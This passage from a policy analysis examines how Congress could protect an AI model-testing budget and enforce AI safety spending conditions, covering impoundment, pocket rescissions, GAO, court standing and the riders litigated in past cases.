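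Opponents reply that existing law deals with waste, because the President can defer spending to save money and ask Congress to cancel funds he does not need. The gunboat law also left Jefferson a choice, since it authorized him to buy up to 15 boats. More importantly, the Constitution requires the President to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and an appropriation is a law. A president who objects to part of a spending bill must veto the whole bill. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let presidents cancel individual items after signing a bill.

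Some conservatives have rejected the executive's argument too. William Rehnquist, then a Justice Department lawyer and later chief justice, advised in 1969 that neither reason nor precedent supported a broad constitutional power to refuse to spend. In September 2026, Republican Senator Mike Rounds called the latest spending cancellations "almost the same thing" as a line-item veto, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators seek ways to curb Trump’s spending cancellations* (2026).

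The reply is stronger than the executive's reading, particularly when the act sets a minimum, because "not less than $40 million" cannot mean a ceiling. Reading an appropriation as a ceiling is most plausible for broad lump sums and for the words "up to", which Congress has often used when funding AI.

### Pocket rescissions

If the money expires first, the President does not have to win the argument over whether he can refuse to spend it. In a pocket rescission, he asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire during the 45 days Congress has to consider the request, which gives him the cancellation without a vote.

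In late August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, much of which would expire on September 30. *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026) reports that this was the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years. Aid groups were already suing over frozen funds, and Amir Ali, a federal district judge in Washington, ordered the administration to commit the expiring money, including about $4 billion covered by the request.

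On September 26 the Supreme Court suspended Ali's order in a brief ruling, with three justices dissenting. The Court found that the government had sufficiently shown, at that early stage, that the Impoundment Control Act prevents private groups from suing under the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce the appropriations. It also found that the harm to the President's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the groups.

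In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan cited a clause saying the Act does not affect anyone's claims in a lawsuit over impoundment. Her reading fits the text better, because under the majority's view, a law that Congress passed to restrain impoundment protects the government from lawsuits by people harmed by impoundment.

The Court wrote that its order was not "a final determination on the merits", and it did not decide whether pocket rescissions are legal. But the money expired four days later, so the order's effect was permanent.

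On September 25, 2026, Trump tried again with domestic programs, asking to cancel about $810 million from 11 accounts. The fiscal year ended five days later, and the House was away until after the November elections. Even if every calendar day had counted, the 45 days would have run until November 9. About $567 million of the total came from services for refugees, people granted asylum and other noncitizens, according to NPR's *What to know about the $810 million in spending* (2026).

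Four days later, GAO concluded in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that a special message does not allow the President to withhold money past its expiration date. The Act requires agencies to make the money available unless Congress cancels it, and agencies cannot make expired funds available. The White House replies that the Act does not expressly prohibit late requests. Vought dismissed GAO as "hyper partisan". Roll Call judged in *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) that the opinion would probably have no practical effect unless GAO went to court.

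Six states and an education group sued. Judge Jia Cobb delayed the expiration of $56 million for housing support services just before the fiscal year ended (Scholtes, Dumay and Cheney 2026, *Barrage of lawsuits targets Trump’s funding cancellation*). Her order was temporary, but it shows that a court can keep money from expiring if someone sues in time.

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, argues in its October analysis *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* that the new request undermines the government's position in the foreign-aid case. Government lawyers had told the Supreme Court that the Act created a dialogue between the President and Congress, and that private lawsuits would interfere with it. But the new request reached Congress while one chamber was away, which left little room for dialogue.

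Other plaintiffs have won in the lower courts since the 2025 order. In September 2026, judges ruled against the administration over canceled teacher-training grants and withheld education research money (Lieberman, 2026, *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule*). The Supreme Court's concern about foreign affairs does not apply to programs like these and would not naturally apply to a domestic AI testing budget. However, an administration could cite CAISI's work on national security and foreign regulation to argue that courts should stay out.

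### The National Science Foundation

The closest case for AI research is at the National Science Foundation, which withheld $1.4 billion over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report that Political Wire quoted in October 2026. That was more than 45 times what Congress set aside for the foundation's National AI Research Resource pilot.

Congress normally gives the foundation two years to commit its research money. Researchers have lost a year, but if the $1.4 billion came from the fiscal 2026 appropriation, the foundation can probably still award it until September 30, 2027. The risk of losing it would be greatest in late summer 2027, when the President could send another last-minute request.

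Whether the withholding breaks the law depends partly on why the foundation held the money. Saving it for better proposals might count as an ordinary delay, but holding it back because the White House wanted a smaller agency would be a deferral for policy reasons, which the Act forbids. The President's request for a much smaller foundation makes the second explanation more plausible but does not prove it.

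The drop in grants is easier to measure. The foundation made about 8,650 awards in fiscal 2025, the fewest since 1985, compared with an average of about 11,380 a year over the previous four years, according to the university association AAU. By September 2026 the agency had issued over 40 percent fewer research grants than in recent years, AIP reported. Astronomy grants had fallen by half. Fewer grants alone do not prove that an agency is withholding money, because it may have made larger awards.

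The administration also wanted to concentrate the foundation's smaller budget on AI, quantum technology and the Genesis Mission, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation. An administration can therefore be enthusiastic about AI and still withhold research money. AI safety research could lose funding if officials saw it as neither a priority for speeding up AI nor part of the science they wanted to protect.

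Congress had tried to prevent uneven cuts with a fiscal 2026 directive that barred the National Science Foundation from cutting any directorate more than 5 percent below its fiscal 2024 level. The agency nevertheless cut the biology directorate by $200 million, according to Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets*. Unnamed sources suspected that the agency wanted the money for X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion program for independent research teams. In its fiscal 2027 documents, the Senate objects that the administration ignored the limit.

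The National Science Foundation's money is vulnerable to being withheld. Congress mostly appropriates it in large accounts and may put directions about particular programs only in the explanatory statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The Impoundment Control Act still covers broad accounts. GAO found in August 2025 that the National Institutes of Health had violated the Act by holding back research grants. In *Department of Health and Human Services*, in October 2026, GAO applied the Act to lump sums at a smaller health research agency.

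Officials can also stop a program by declaring it unconstitutional. In August 2026 the Justice Department told the foundation that three education programs intended to increase racial and ethnic diversity were unconstitutional. The foundation may move the programs' funding, about $104 million, to other education work, according to AIP's *The Week of August 17, 2026* (2026). AI testing would be much harder to attack on that ground, since it does not select people by race.

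OMB can also refuse to release the money. AIP's *The Week of Feb 16, 2026* (2026) reported that NASA paused 17 projects in February, and that its letter to NASA centers indicated the White House might use apportionment to stop further spending on them. OMB could use apportionment the same way to stop a CAISI director who wanted to run tests.

### Which wording makes refusal harder?

The fiscal 2026 appropriations acts set deadlines for sending out grants in a few programs, required some agencies to disclose terminations, and directed certain agencies to keep enough staff for their legal duties. *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026), from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, concludes that some of these provisions helped particular programs, but that the administration often ignored directions that were not in the act or had no means of enforcement.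 The think tank opposes the administration's cuts, but the foundation's treatment of the 5 percent limit supports the paper's conclusion.

The Senate's draft of the bill that funds CAISI contains three provisions that drafters could adapt for CAISI with small changes, since all three apply to the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) would require a trade agency to spend "not less than" $16.4 million on enforcing trade duties on Chinese goods. It would also keep $102 million of that agency's budget available until September 2028. For economic development grants, it would make a table in the explanatory statement binding, so the department would have to follow the listed purposes and amounts.

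The committee's explanatory statement also describes a general provision to ensure that law enforcement grants go out in a "timely, orderly, and predictable manner". Its protections for the National Science Foundation are weaker. Stand Up for Science Foundation reports that the Senate's report language rejects the elimination of the social sciences directorate and requires timely calls for proposals. The Senate drafts also add reporting and notification requirements, including for spending plans. These would help Congress notice a delay, but the administration has often ignored directions outside the act.

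Suppose Congress gives CAISI $40 million for model testing, four times its current maximum, in an act that becomes law on March 1, 2027. The table shows what each wording would add.

| Wording | Recent example | Benefit for the testing budget | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not less than $40 million" | Senate draft, trade enforcement | NIST cannot lawfully spend the money on other work | NIST could count ordinary measurement research as testing |
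| Two-year availability | Senate draft, trade agency | The money does not expire in September 2027 | Officials have a lawful reason to wait |
| Spending deadline | Fiscal 2026 acts, certain grants | A missed date is easy to prove | Officials may rush into poor contracts |
| Staffing floor | Fiscal 2026 acts, certain agencies | The department cannot empty the center by leaving jobs vacant | Officials could reassign unqualified staff |
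| Monthly spending reports | House energy bill, nuclear regulator | Congress sees delays early | A report does not release any money |

A spending minimum alone would not stop a pocket rescission. If the $40 million were available for only one year, the president could withhold it until it expired by sending Congress a rescission request after mid-August 2027. A long August recess would pause the 45-day clock, so even a request sent in July might work.

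With two-year money, the administration would have to release the funds that fall if Congress had not canceled them, and CAISI would still have most of a year to use them. The danger would return in August 2028. Money available "until expended" would remove it completely, but officials could then hold the money for years while insisting that they still planned to spend it. A two-year limit with a deadline halfway through is better, because GAO, Congress or a court would still have time to act after a missed deadline:

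> Not less than $40,000,000 shall be for testing AI models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to remain available until September 30, 2028. The Secretary shall obligate not less than $20,000,000 of this amount by September 30, 2027. No official may withhold any of this amount from obligation during the last 180 days of its availability.

The 180-day clause targets pocket rescissions. During that time, the President could still propose a cancellation but could not freeze the money while Congress considered it. Senator Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said in September that lawmakers were already looking at language against pocket rescissions for the fiscal 2027 deal. Senator Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, wanted Congress to consider changing the Impoundment Control Act itself. Senator Patty Murray, the committee's senior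 Democrat, doubted that Republicans would agree, because they had blocked earlier attempts. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, defended the cancellations as a way to cut waste. A government-wide ban would protect CAISI better than a clause covering only CAISI, because negotiators would be less likely to trade it away.

The act should set a minimum number of staff, because a direction to keep "sufficient" staff would let the department decide how many that is. A minimum of 60 testers, at an assumed $250,000 each, would cost $15 million a year and leave the rest for computing and outside evaluators. The act should also require technical qualifications, so that the department could not fill the jobs with administrators from elsewhere in NIST.

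Monthly reports would show whether the plan was on track. Spending at an even pace over the 19 months would come to about $2.1 million a month, or nearly $13 million by the end of August 2027. If a report showed only $3 million by then, the committees would still have time to act before the September deadline. The report should separate signed contracts from plans and state how much OMB has apportioned, because that figure would show whether the delay was at NIST or the White House.

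None of this wording forces a determined administration to act without a lawsuit, and a freeze on a testing center's money could be harder to challenge in court. The foreign-aid groups and the states could point to money they expected to receive. If CAISI spent its whole budget on federal employees and computers, it would be hard to find anyone outside the government who had lost money. Congress could reserve part of the $40 million for contracts or grants to outside evaluators, which would give some organizations a financial reason to challenge a freeze.

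Congress can also tie the testing money to something the administration wants. It could withhold part of the Commerce Secretary's own office budget until CAISI has committed the first $20 million, as the House energy bill would do to the Army's civil works office. A stronger link would combine the set-aside with a ban on deploying federally funded models that no evaluator has certified. An administration that withheld the evaluators' money would then delay its own Genesis Mission models. The backup evaluator in the sample condition would need guaranteed money too, or officials could block certification by withholding funds from both.

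## Will a spending condition hold up in law, and who can enforce it?

An agency that dislikes a safety condition can challenge it as unconstitutional or violate it. The constitutional argument would probably fail against a ban on deploying untested AI models at civilian laboratories, because Congress has wide power over what it funds. Violation is the bigger danger, since few people could sue the agency.

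### What Congress may not do with its money

In 1943 Congress used an appropriations rider to cut off the pay of three federal employees whom a House committee had accused of subversive ties. The rider barred salaries for Robert Morss Lovett, Goodwin Watson and William Dodd Jr. unless the President reappointed them with the Senate's consent. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court held that the rider was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial. The Constitution forbids such laws, even when Congress enacts them through an appropriation.

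A spending condition that names an organization is less risky than one that names a person. In 2010 an appeals court upheld riders that denied federal money to ACORN, a network of community organizing groups, because it did not regard the loss of funds as punishment. In 2018 another appeals court upheld a ban on Kaspersky Lab software in federal systems because Congress had a reasonable security purpose. The Pentagon's exclusion of DeepSeek resembles the Kaspersky law. A rider that named the Genesis Mission's director and cut off that person's salary would look much more like the one in *Lovett*.

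Congress also may not keep a veto over decisions it has delegated. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa. Immigration officials let him remain in the United States, but the House voted to deport him under a law that gave either chamber that power. The Supreme Court struck down the veto because Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and sending it to the President. A committee therefore cannot do so by refusing to approve spending.

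Congress has kept writing committee approval clauses anyway, and agencies have usually honored them. President Reagan objected to several in 1984, and the House Appropriations Committee responded by threatening to remove NASA's flexibility to exceed its spending caps. NASA's administrator, James Beggs, promised in writing to keep seeking the committees' approval. That bargain worked because NASA wanted the flexibility and expected the committee to carry out its threat.

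A certificate from an executive official, such as the one the sample condition requires from CAISI, does not raise the *Chadha* problem, but Congress could not assign the certification to GAO. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the comptroller general, who heads GAO, may not carry out laws because Congress can remove him.

The sample condition's private backup evaluator might also draw a legal challenge. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a private company's role in running a federal telephone subsidy fund, partly because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decision. Congress could reduce the risk by having a federal official sign the certificate, within a fixed number of days, based on the private firm's results.

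Congress also can't use spending conditions to override powers that belong to the President alone. The President has few such powers over civilian science, but how far they extend over military AI is disputed. The Constitution makes the President commander in chief and gives Congress the power to raise armies and make rules for them. Congress has a strong legal basis for requiring tests before the Pentagon buys an AI targeting system, but a condition dictating how commanders use that system during a battle would face a serious objection. Courts have seldom ruled on where Congress's power ends and the President's begins.

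Even a notice requirement can provoke this argument. In May 2014 the Defense Department sent five Taliban detainees from Guantánamo Bay to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl. An appropriations act required 30 days' notice to Congress, which the department did not give. The administration argued that waiting would have endangered Bergdahl's life and that applying the requirement would have been unconstitutional. GAO found that the department had broken the law by spending at least $988,400 on the transfer. The sample condition requires three days' notice before a waiver, and that requirement would face the same argument during a cyberattack.

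Congress may not use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded program. A 2003 law on HIV/AIDS funding required most recipients to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down that requirement 6–2. It distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to regulate speech outside the program.

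Congress could therefore require an AI company in the Genesis Mission to test its federally funded model and report the results. It could not make the company endorse a position on AI risk, or bar it from using its own money to lobby against AI regulation. A requirement to publish safety plans for models the company built without federal funds would be harder to classify, and the company could plausibly argue that the condition reached beyond the program.

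### The 2011 dispute over contacts with China

The clearest modern case of an agency openly spending money against a rider involved the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), whose director advises the President on science. Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funded OSTP and NASA, added a rider to the full-year spending law of April 15, 2011. It barred both agencies from using the law's money for any two-way cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a later law authorized it.

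The rider conflicted with OSTP's existing duty to coordinate work for the American government under a 1979 science agreement with China, which the two countries had extended in January 2011.

Three weeks after the rider became law, OSTP Director John Holdren met China's science minister in Washington. *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Armstrong 2011), testimony by the GAO lawyer responsible for appropriations opinions, describes the events of May 6 to 10. Holdren opened and closed a dialogue on innovation policy, where American officials pressed China to drop procurement and intellectual property policies they considered discriminatory. OSTP hosted a dinner for the visitors, and Holdren spoke about climate science at a larger meeting led by the Treasury and State Departments. OSTP put its costs at about $3,500, including the time of nine employees.

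On May 11, Wolf asked GAO for an opinion. OSTP did not deny that the rider covered its conduct, but argued that the President alone decides who speaks for the United States abroad, so Congress could not stop him from using Holdren.

The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of the Office of Science and Technology* (2011) supported OSTP. The department's lawyers wrote that Congress may decline to fund an activity or attach conditions to its funding, but may not use appropriations to "control a Presidential power that is beyond its direct control". They concluded that the President's power over diplomacy covered most, if not all, of the activities OSTP had asked about, including staff preparation, travel, translation, meals and small gifts.

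Under the opinion, Congress could still use the rider to restrict work that was not diplomatic, including carrying out agreements already negotiated. For example, the lawyers wrote, Congress could refuse to pay for OSTP's part in a conference where American businesses worked out how to meet energy efficiency targets that OSTP had agreed on with China. They advised OSTP to treat the unconstitutional uses of the rider as removed and the rest as binding.

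GAO reached the opposite result on October 11 because it did not consider whether the rider was constitutional. It found the rider's wording plain and concluded that OSTP had violated it. GAO leaves constitutional questions to the courts and applies a statute as written until a court strikes it down, and no court had reviewed the rider.

The Justice Department had strong legal support for its view that Congress cannot choose the President's negotiators. Its view that the President's power over negotiations also covers gifts and follow-up work is more debatable, and executive branch lawyers have an interest in reading executive power broadly. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a passport law that intruded on the President's power to recognize foreign governments, but it declined to endorse an unbounded presidential power over foreign relations.

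SpaceNews reported that Wolf next asked the Justice Department, whose advice Holdren had followed, to hold him "to full account". Nobody was prosecuted. At a House hearing on November 2, Holdren explained that he had sought the advice because of OSTP's role in diplomacy with China (The Washington Times, 2011).

Congress had more success with OSTP's budget. In July the House Appropriations Committee had approved $3 million for the office, less than half of its $6.6 million budget, and complained of its "disregard" for the rider, according to Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP*. The final law provided $4.5 million, a cut of about a third. It also replaced the rider's flat ban with a rule allowing contacts if the agency certified to the committees beforehand that they posed no risk of transferring sensitive technology.

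The same argument could arise over the Energy Department's $1 billion partnership with Japan. By the Justice Department's reasoning, Congress could not stop officials from discussing AI cooperation with Japan, but it could bar them from spending money to send an uncertified model there. The executive has much less to object to in a safety condition that regulates models but not meetings.

### The Antideficiency Act

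GAO found that OSTP had also violated the Antideficiency Act, which bars officials from spending more than Congress has provided. If Congress forbids a use of money, the amount available for that use is zero, so spending even $3,500 exceeds it. The same reasoning would apply to money spent on deploying an uncertified AI model.

An official who violates the Act can face suspension without pay or dismissal. A knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison. Parts of the Act date from 1870, but there is no known prosecution under it. The Justice Department, which decides whether to bring charges, is unlikely to charge officials for following its own advice.

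The threat of prosecution still has some force. The time limit for charging federal crimes is usually five years, so an official who broke an AI rider in 2027 could face charges under the next president. But a written Justice Department opinion approving the spending would make a willful violation very hard to prove, and an administration determined to ignore a rider would probably obtain such an opinion.

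The Act is also hard to apply to the national laboratories because it covers federal officers and employees, while contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories. A laboratory director who connected an uncertified model to equipment would usually be a contractor's employee. The person at legal risk would be the federal official who authorized the payment, who might know little about the model. A condition should therefore require the paying official to have the certificate before releasing money.

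Agencies must report violations to the President and Congress, and since 2004 they have had to send GAO a copy the same day, according to GAO. An agency that denies any violation is unlikely to report one. After the 2018–19 shutdown, GAO found that several agencies had spent money they did not have and warned it would treat repeat cases as knowing and willful. The White House budget office's general counsel responded by reminding agencies that GAO's views do not bind the executive branch.

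### GAO and its next leader

GAO can investigate on its own authority or at the request of Congress, and agency officials can ask GAO in advance whether a payment is lawful. Its opinions give members of Congress a legal finding from outside the administration. But its power to sue under the Impoundment Control Act covers money an agency withholds, so GAO could not use that power to stop an agency from spending on a forbidden AI project.

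GAO has lacked a permanent head for almost a year. Orice Williams Brown has been acting comptroller general since December 30, 2025 (GAO, *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*). *Is the GAO the Next Battlefield* (Lawrence, 2026) described the vacancy as a chance for Congress to reassert itself or retreat further.

On November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, deputy director for management at the White House budget office, to a 15-year term as head of GAO. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) notes that no top official of that office had ever been nominated to lead GAO, which has repeatedly accused the administration of withholding money illegally.

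The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO by 8 to 7 on December 1, with every Democrat opposed. Bracken (2026), in *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*, reported that Ueland had promised not to be "a stooge" or "a lackey". Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, answered that Ueland had merely repeated the President's opposition to the Impoundment Control Act. The White House had also skipped the usual selection process, in which a bipartisan, 10-member commission from both chambers recommends at least three candidates. In an open letter, 540 former GAO employees warned that even strong evidence is easy to dismiss if one party regards the agency's leader as partisan.

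The full Senate has not voted on Ueland's nomination. Republicans want to confirm as many nominees as possible before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, has kept Ueland out of a planned group vote (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*). Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, has said he is concerned that the choice is too partisan.

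If the Senate confirms Ueland, the new Congress could not easily replace him. *The changing of GAO's guard*, by the Washington ethics watchdog CREW, explains that only Congress can remove a comptroller general, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution for cause. The President can veto a joint resolution. A comptroller general who shared the budget office's view of presidential power could read an AI condition narrowly, or decline to sue when an agency withheld testing money. Career staff would still do the audits. A future comptroller general could reverse a legal opinion, but perhaps not until the 2040s.

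Congress should therefore avoid making GAO the only check on an AI condition. Under the sample condition, the committees would get the test results directly and could recognize a breach without a GAO opinion.

### Inspectors general and Congress's own tools

The Energy and Commerce Departments each have an inspector general, who can demand records, interview staff and investigate complaints. An inspector general could compare a laboratory's computing logs with its certificates and tell Congress about any model that lacked one, but cannot stop a payment.

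The President can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen, including the Energy Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

Congress can act through hearings, subpoenas and delays to nominations. A hearing makes officials explain themselves, as Holdren had to, but it doesn't stop them from spending. Senators once had more power to delay a nominee for months by refusing to agree to a quick vote. The Republican majority weakened that tactic in 2025 by allowing the Senate to confirm many nominees at once, but Tillis's stand on Ueland shows that a member of the majority can still insist that a nominee be considered separately.

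A budget cut is a real penalty, so its target matters. Taking money from CAISI because the Energy Department ignored a test would punish the wrong agency. Cutting the Energy Secretary's own office budget would penalize the officials responsible. Under the Holman rule, the House has at times also allowed amendments to spending bills that cut an individual official's salary. Cutting a named official's salary to $1 would raise the bill-of-attainder question that the Court answered in *Lovett*, while cutting an office's general funds would not.

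### When defendants enforced a rider

Courts have enforced at least one spending rider on behalf of people harmed by the spending. Since December 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department from using its money to prevent states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Marijuana remained illegal under federal law, and prosecutors kept bringing cases, arguing that the rider protected only the states.

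The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. McIntosh* (2016) covered ten consolidated appeals and petitions from California and Washington. The court held that the defendants could invoke the rider because the government was prosecuting them with money that they argued Congress had not provided. It also held that prosecuting individuals interferes with a state's law in practice. But the rider protected only people who had fully complied with state law, and each defendant had to prove that at a hearing.

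In *United States v. Pisarski* (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that barred the government from spending any more on prosecuting two men, because they had shown that they followed California's rules. Both had pleaded guilty before Congress adopted the rider.

The full-compliance test left many defendants open to prosecution. In another case, the Ninth Circuit (2020) recounted sending a man's conspiracy case, in which he had been sentenced to 162 months, back to the trial court solely for a hearing on his compliance. The First Circuit adopted a more forgiving test in 2022, so the same rider now protects different conduct in different parts of the country. *McIntosh* also warned that the protection was temporary, since Congress could restore the money and prosecutors could then resume their cases.

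An AI safety rider would seldom produce a plaintiff like these, because the government would be spending money to build or use a model, and most people at risk from it would not yet have been harmed. The closest parallel would be a rider against using uncertified AI in criminal investigations. A defendant identified by such a system could object, though a court might hold that the rider barred the government from paying for the system but not from prosecuting the defendant.

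### Who could sue over an AI safety rider?

If the Energy Department breached the sample condition by letting a laboratory connect an uncertified model to its robotic equipment, anyone suing over it in federal court would need standing. That requires a concrete injury that the breach caused and a court order could remedy. Being a taxpayer is almost never enough. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that a taxpayer lacked standing to force publication of the CIA's budget.

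A rival applicant for the same funds would have the best chance among private parties of enforcing a condition in court. The stem-cell litigation established that researchers can sue when unlawful funding increases competition for grants. A university that had paid for safety tests could argue that it lost an award to a laboratory that had skipped them. Its case would be weaker if the laboratory had won the award lawfully and only later ignored the deployment ban, because the university would have lost the award before the violation. The government would also cite the Supreme Court's 2025 foreign-aid order to oppose private suits, though that dispute was about money the administration refused to spend.

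If the award were a procurement contract, a losing bidder could take the faster route of filing a protest with GAO. The protest normally pauses the contract while GAO decides, within 100 days, whether the agency followed the rules. This process generally would not cover Genesis research grants or work that the department assigns to its own laboratories.

A laboratory employee would not have standing just for knowing about the breach. If the employee worked beside equipment the model controlled, the physical danger might be enough, but a judge would want evidence that the risk was real and imminent. Federal law protects contractor employees who report violations or dangers, and an employee fired for reporting one could seek reinstatement and back pay. The model could stay in use even if the employee won.

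The employee might also sue under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf when a contractor obtains federal funds by deception, and keep a share of the money recovered. The suit could succeed if the laboratory had falsely told the department that its model had a certificate. It would probably fail if department officials knew the truth and paid anyway, since that suggests the condition did not matter to them. The Justice Department can also ask a court to dismiss these private suits.

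States can sue when federal action costs them money, as the six that challenged the September spending cancellation did. New Mexico or Tennessee, which host major laboratories, could point to the expense of responding to an accident, but courts usually reject claims based on harm that may never happen. Congress could give states a stronger case by requiring the department to notify the host state and consider its objections before deployment. A state the department bypassed would then have lost a specific legal right, as well as facing a possible danger. Congress cannot remove the need for a real injury, but courts are more flexible about how soon the injury must occur when an agency has denied someone a required procedure.

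Courts have not settled whether a chamber of Congress can sue to enforce its spending laws. Individual members generally cannot sue over lost legislative power, under *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). In 2015 a federal judge let the House sue the Obama administration for paying health insurers without an appropriation, and ruled for the House the next year, but the parties settled before an appeals court decided the case. In the border wall case, an appeals court let the House argue that the administration had spent money without an appropriation, but not that it had broken ordinary statutes. The Supreme Court later set that decision aside because the dispute had ended.

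Under these cases, the House has a stronger argument when a condition is written as a limit on money. If the act provides that "no funds" are available for an uncertified model and the department funds one anyway, the House can argue that the department spent money Congress never appropriated. Breaching an order to test models looks like an ordinary violation of a statute. The government would respond that violating a rider is also a statutory matter, and the Supreme Court has held that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

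A chamber would probably do better suing for information. In 2020 the full federal appeals court in Washington held that a House committee had standing to enforce a subpoena to a former White House counsel, because his refusal to testify denied it testimony it claimed a right to. If the evaluator had to send its test results to both appropriations committees, a refusal to hand them over would injure the committees directly. Congress should expressly authorize either chamber to sue, because judges later ruled in the same case that no law gave the House a right to do so. With Democrats in control of both chambers from January, a vote to sue the administration is more likely than it was in 2026, but a court might still take years to rule.

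### Does spending law depend on Congress?

Samuel Bagenstos, a University of Michigan law professor who was general counsel of the White House budget office under President Biden, argued in 2026 that enforcement is weak because courts and GAO developed spending law on the assumption that Congress would police it. Agencies could receive large sums for vaguely defined purposes because they had to ask Congress for money every year, and Congress could refuse. Courts could stay out of spending disputes because Congress had a faster remedy than a lawsuit. GAO's opinions mattered because committees acted on them.

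Bagenstos says that assumption no longer holds. The administration has withheld money on a large scale and told agencies to disregard GAO, and Congress has imposed almost no penalty. He notes that Democrats had the votes to block funding in 2025 but did not demand new protections for the power of the purse, and that Congress responded in the fiscal 2026 acts mainly by writing more specific provisions.

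Bagenstos wants Congress to write penalties that take effect automatically. An act could hold back money for something the President wants until agencies commit money for something he dislikes, or stop paying the responsible political appointees if they miss a spending deadline. Congress could also fund agencies for only a couple of months at a time, or set the release schedule itself so that the budget office could not delay the money. Bagenstos would let grant recipients seek immediate court orders, but he doubts that judges can do most of the enforcing. Many disputes lack a proper plaintiff, and judges have no clear test for when staff cuts amount to an unlawful refusal to spend. He also expects the present Supreme Court to favor the President.

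Other scholars would give courts and GAO a larger role. Gillian Metzger of Columbia tentatively argues that courts should enforce specific limits in appropriations acts, mainly by letting Congress sue more often. Eloise Pasachoff of Georgetown would strengthen GAO's powers to investigate and sue. Bagenstos replies that the Supreme Court might let a president fire a comptroller general who sued, or might hold that GAO has no standing. Ueland's nomination raises a more immediate problem, because GAO would need a leader willing to use any new powers to sue.

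Bagenstos's doubts about judges are more persuasive for broad appropriations than for a precise AI condition. A court cannot easily decide how many employees CAISI needs, but it can determine whether a model had a certificate on the day the laboratory deployed it. He accepts that specific restrictions may suit judicial review. The marijuana cases support that view, since judges repeatedly applied a one-sentence rider to complicated facts. Even a precise condition would have few plaintiffs to enforce it, and wording can only partly solve that problem.

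His proposals for Congress also have drawbacks. Two-month appropriations would make it difficult for a laboratory to hire testers or sign a long computing contract, and each deadline would risk another shutdown. The President could veto automatic penalties, so Congress would probably have to put them in a bill he needs and be willing to let funding lapse if he refuses to sign. Bagenstos doubts that enough members will do this, because they tend to put their party ahead of Congress. Democrats may be more willing to confront a Republican president in 2027, but if enforcement works only when different parties control Congress and the White House, an AI condition would go unenforced for years at a time.

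## Which federal support for AI does a spending condition miss?

A rider applies to appropriated money, but the government also supports AI companies with data, land, credit and tax relief, and it accepts computing power that they donate. An annual rider can reach some of this support indirectly, because officials on federal salaries must sign the agreements. Congress would need other laws to reach the rest.

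| Support | What an annual rider can reach | Law that would reach the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, models and tokens that companies donate | Work by federally paid staff | An authorization act on laboratory partnerships |
| 2025 reconciliation money for AI | Remaining balances, if the rider covers other acts | An authorization act, or terms in the next reconciliation act |
| Unspent money from earlier years | All of it, if the rider names prior acts | None needed |
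| Loans and loan guarantees | New commitments | The statute behind each loan program |
| Tax relief | Almost nothing | The tax code |
| Government shareholdings | New purchases | A law on how agencies buy and vote shares |
| Leases of federal land | The signing of new leases | A law setting lease terms |
| Unpaid testing agreements | CAISI's side of the agreement | A law requiring developers to take part |
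| Classified programs | All of them, though few people can check | The intelligence and defense authorization acts |

### Company pledges to the Genesis Mission

Wilkinson reported in November that companies had pledged $2.5 billion in computing, model access and tokens (the units developers use to meter model use). That is more than five times the one-year ceiling the Senate draft would put on the Energy Department's work on the Genesis Mission, and the ceiling does not count donations. A tight limit on federal dollars could therefore make the Mission more dependent on its donors.

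In July the Department of Energy (2026) put the total at more than $800 million, including cloud services, scientific expertise and some direct funding. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that by October, 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion, led by Nvidia with $1 billion, AMD with $500 million and OpenAI with $200 million. *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (IANS, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each. The other six companies therefore account for about $400 million.

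These pledges are less certain than appropriations. Nvidia's $1 billion covers five years (Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*). Slides from Idaho National Laboratory describe what consortium members "intend to contribute" (Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*). Computing credits probably also cost a company much less to supply than their stated value.

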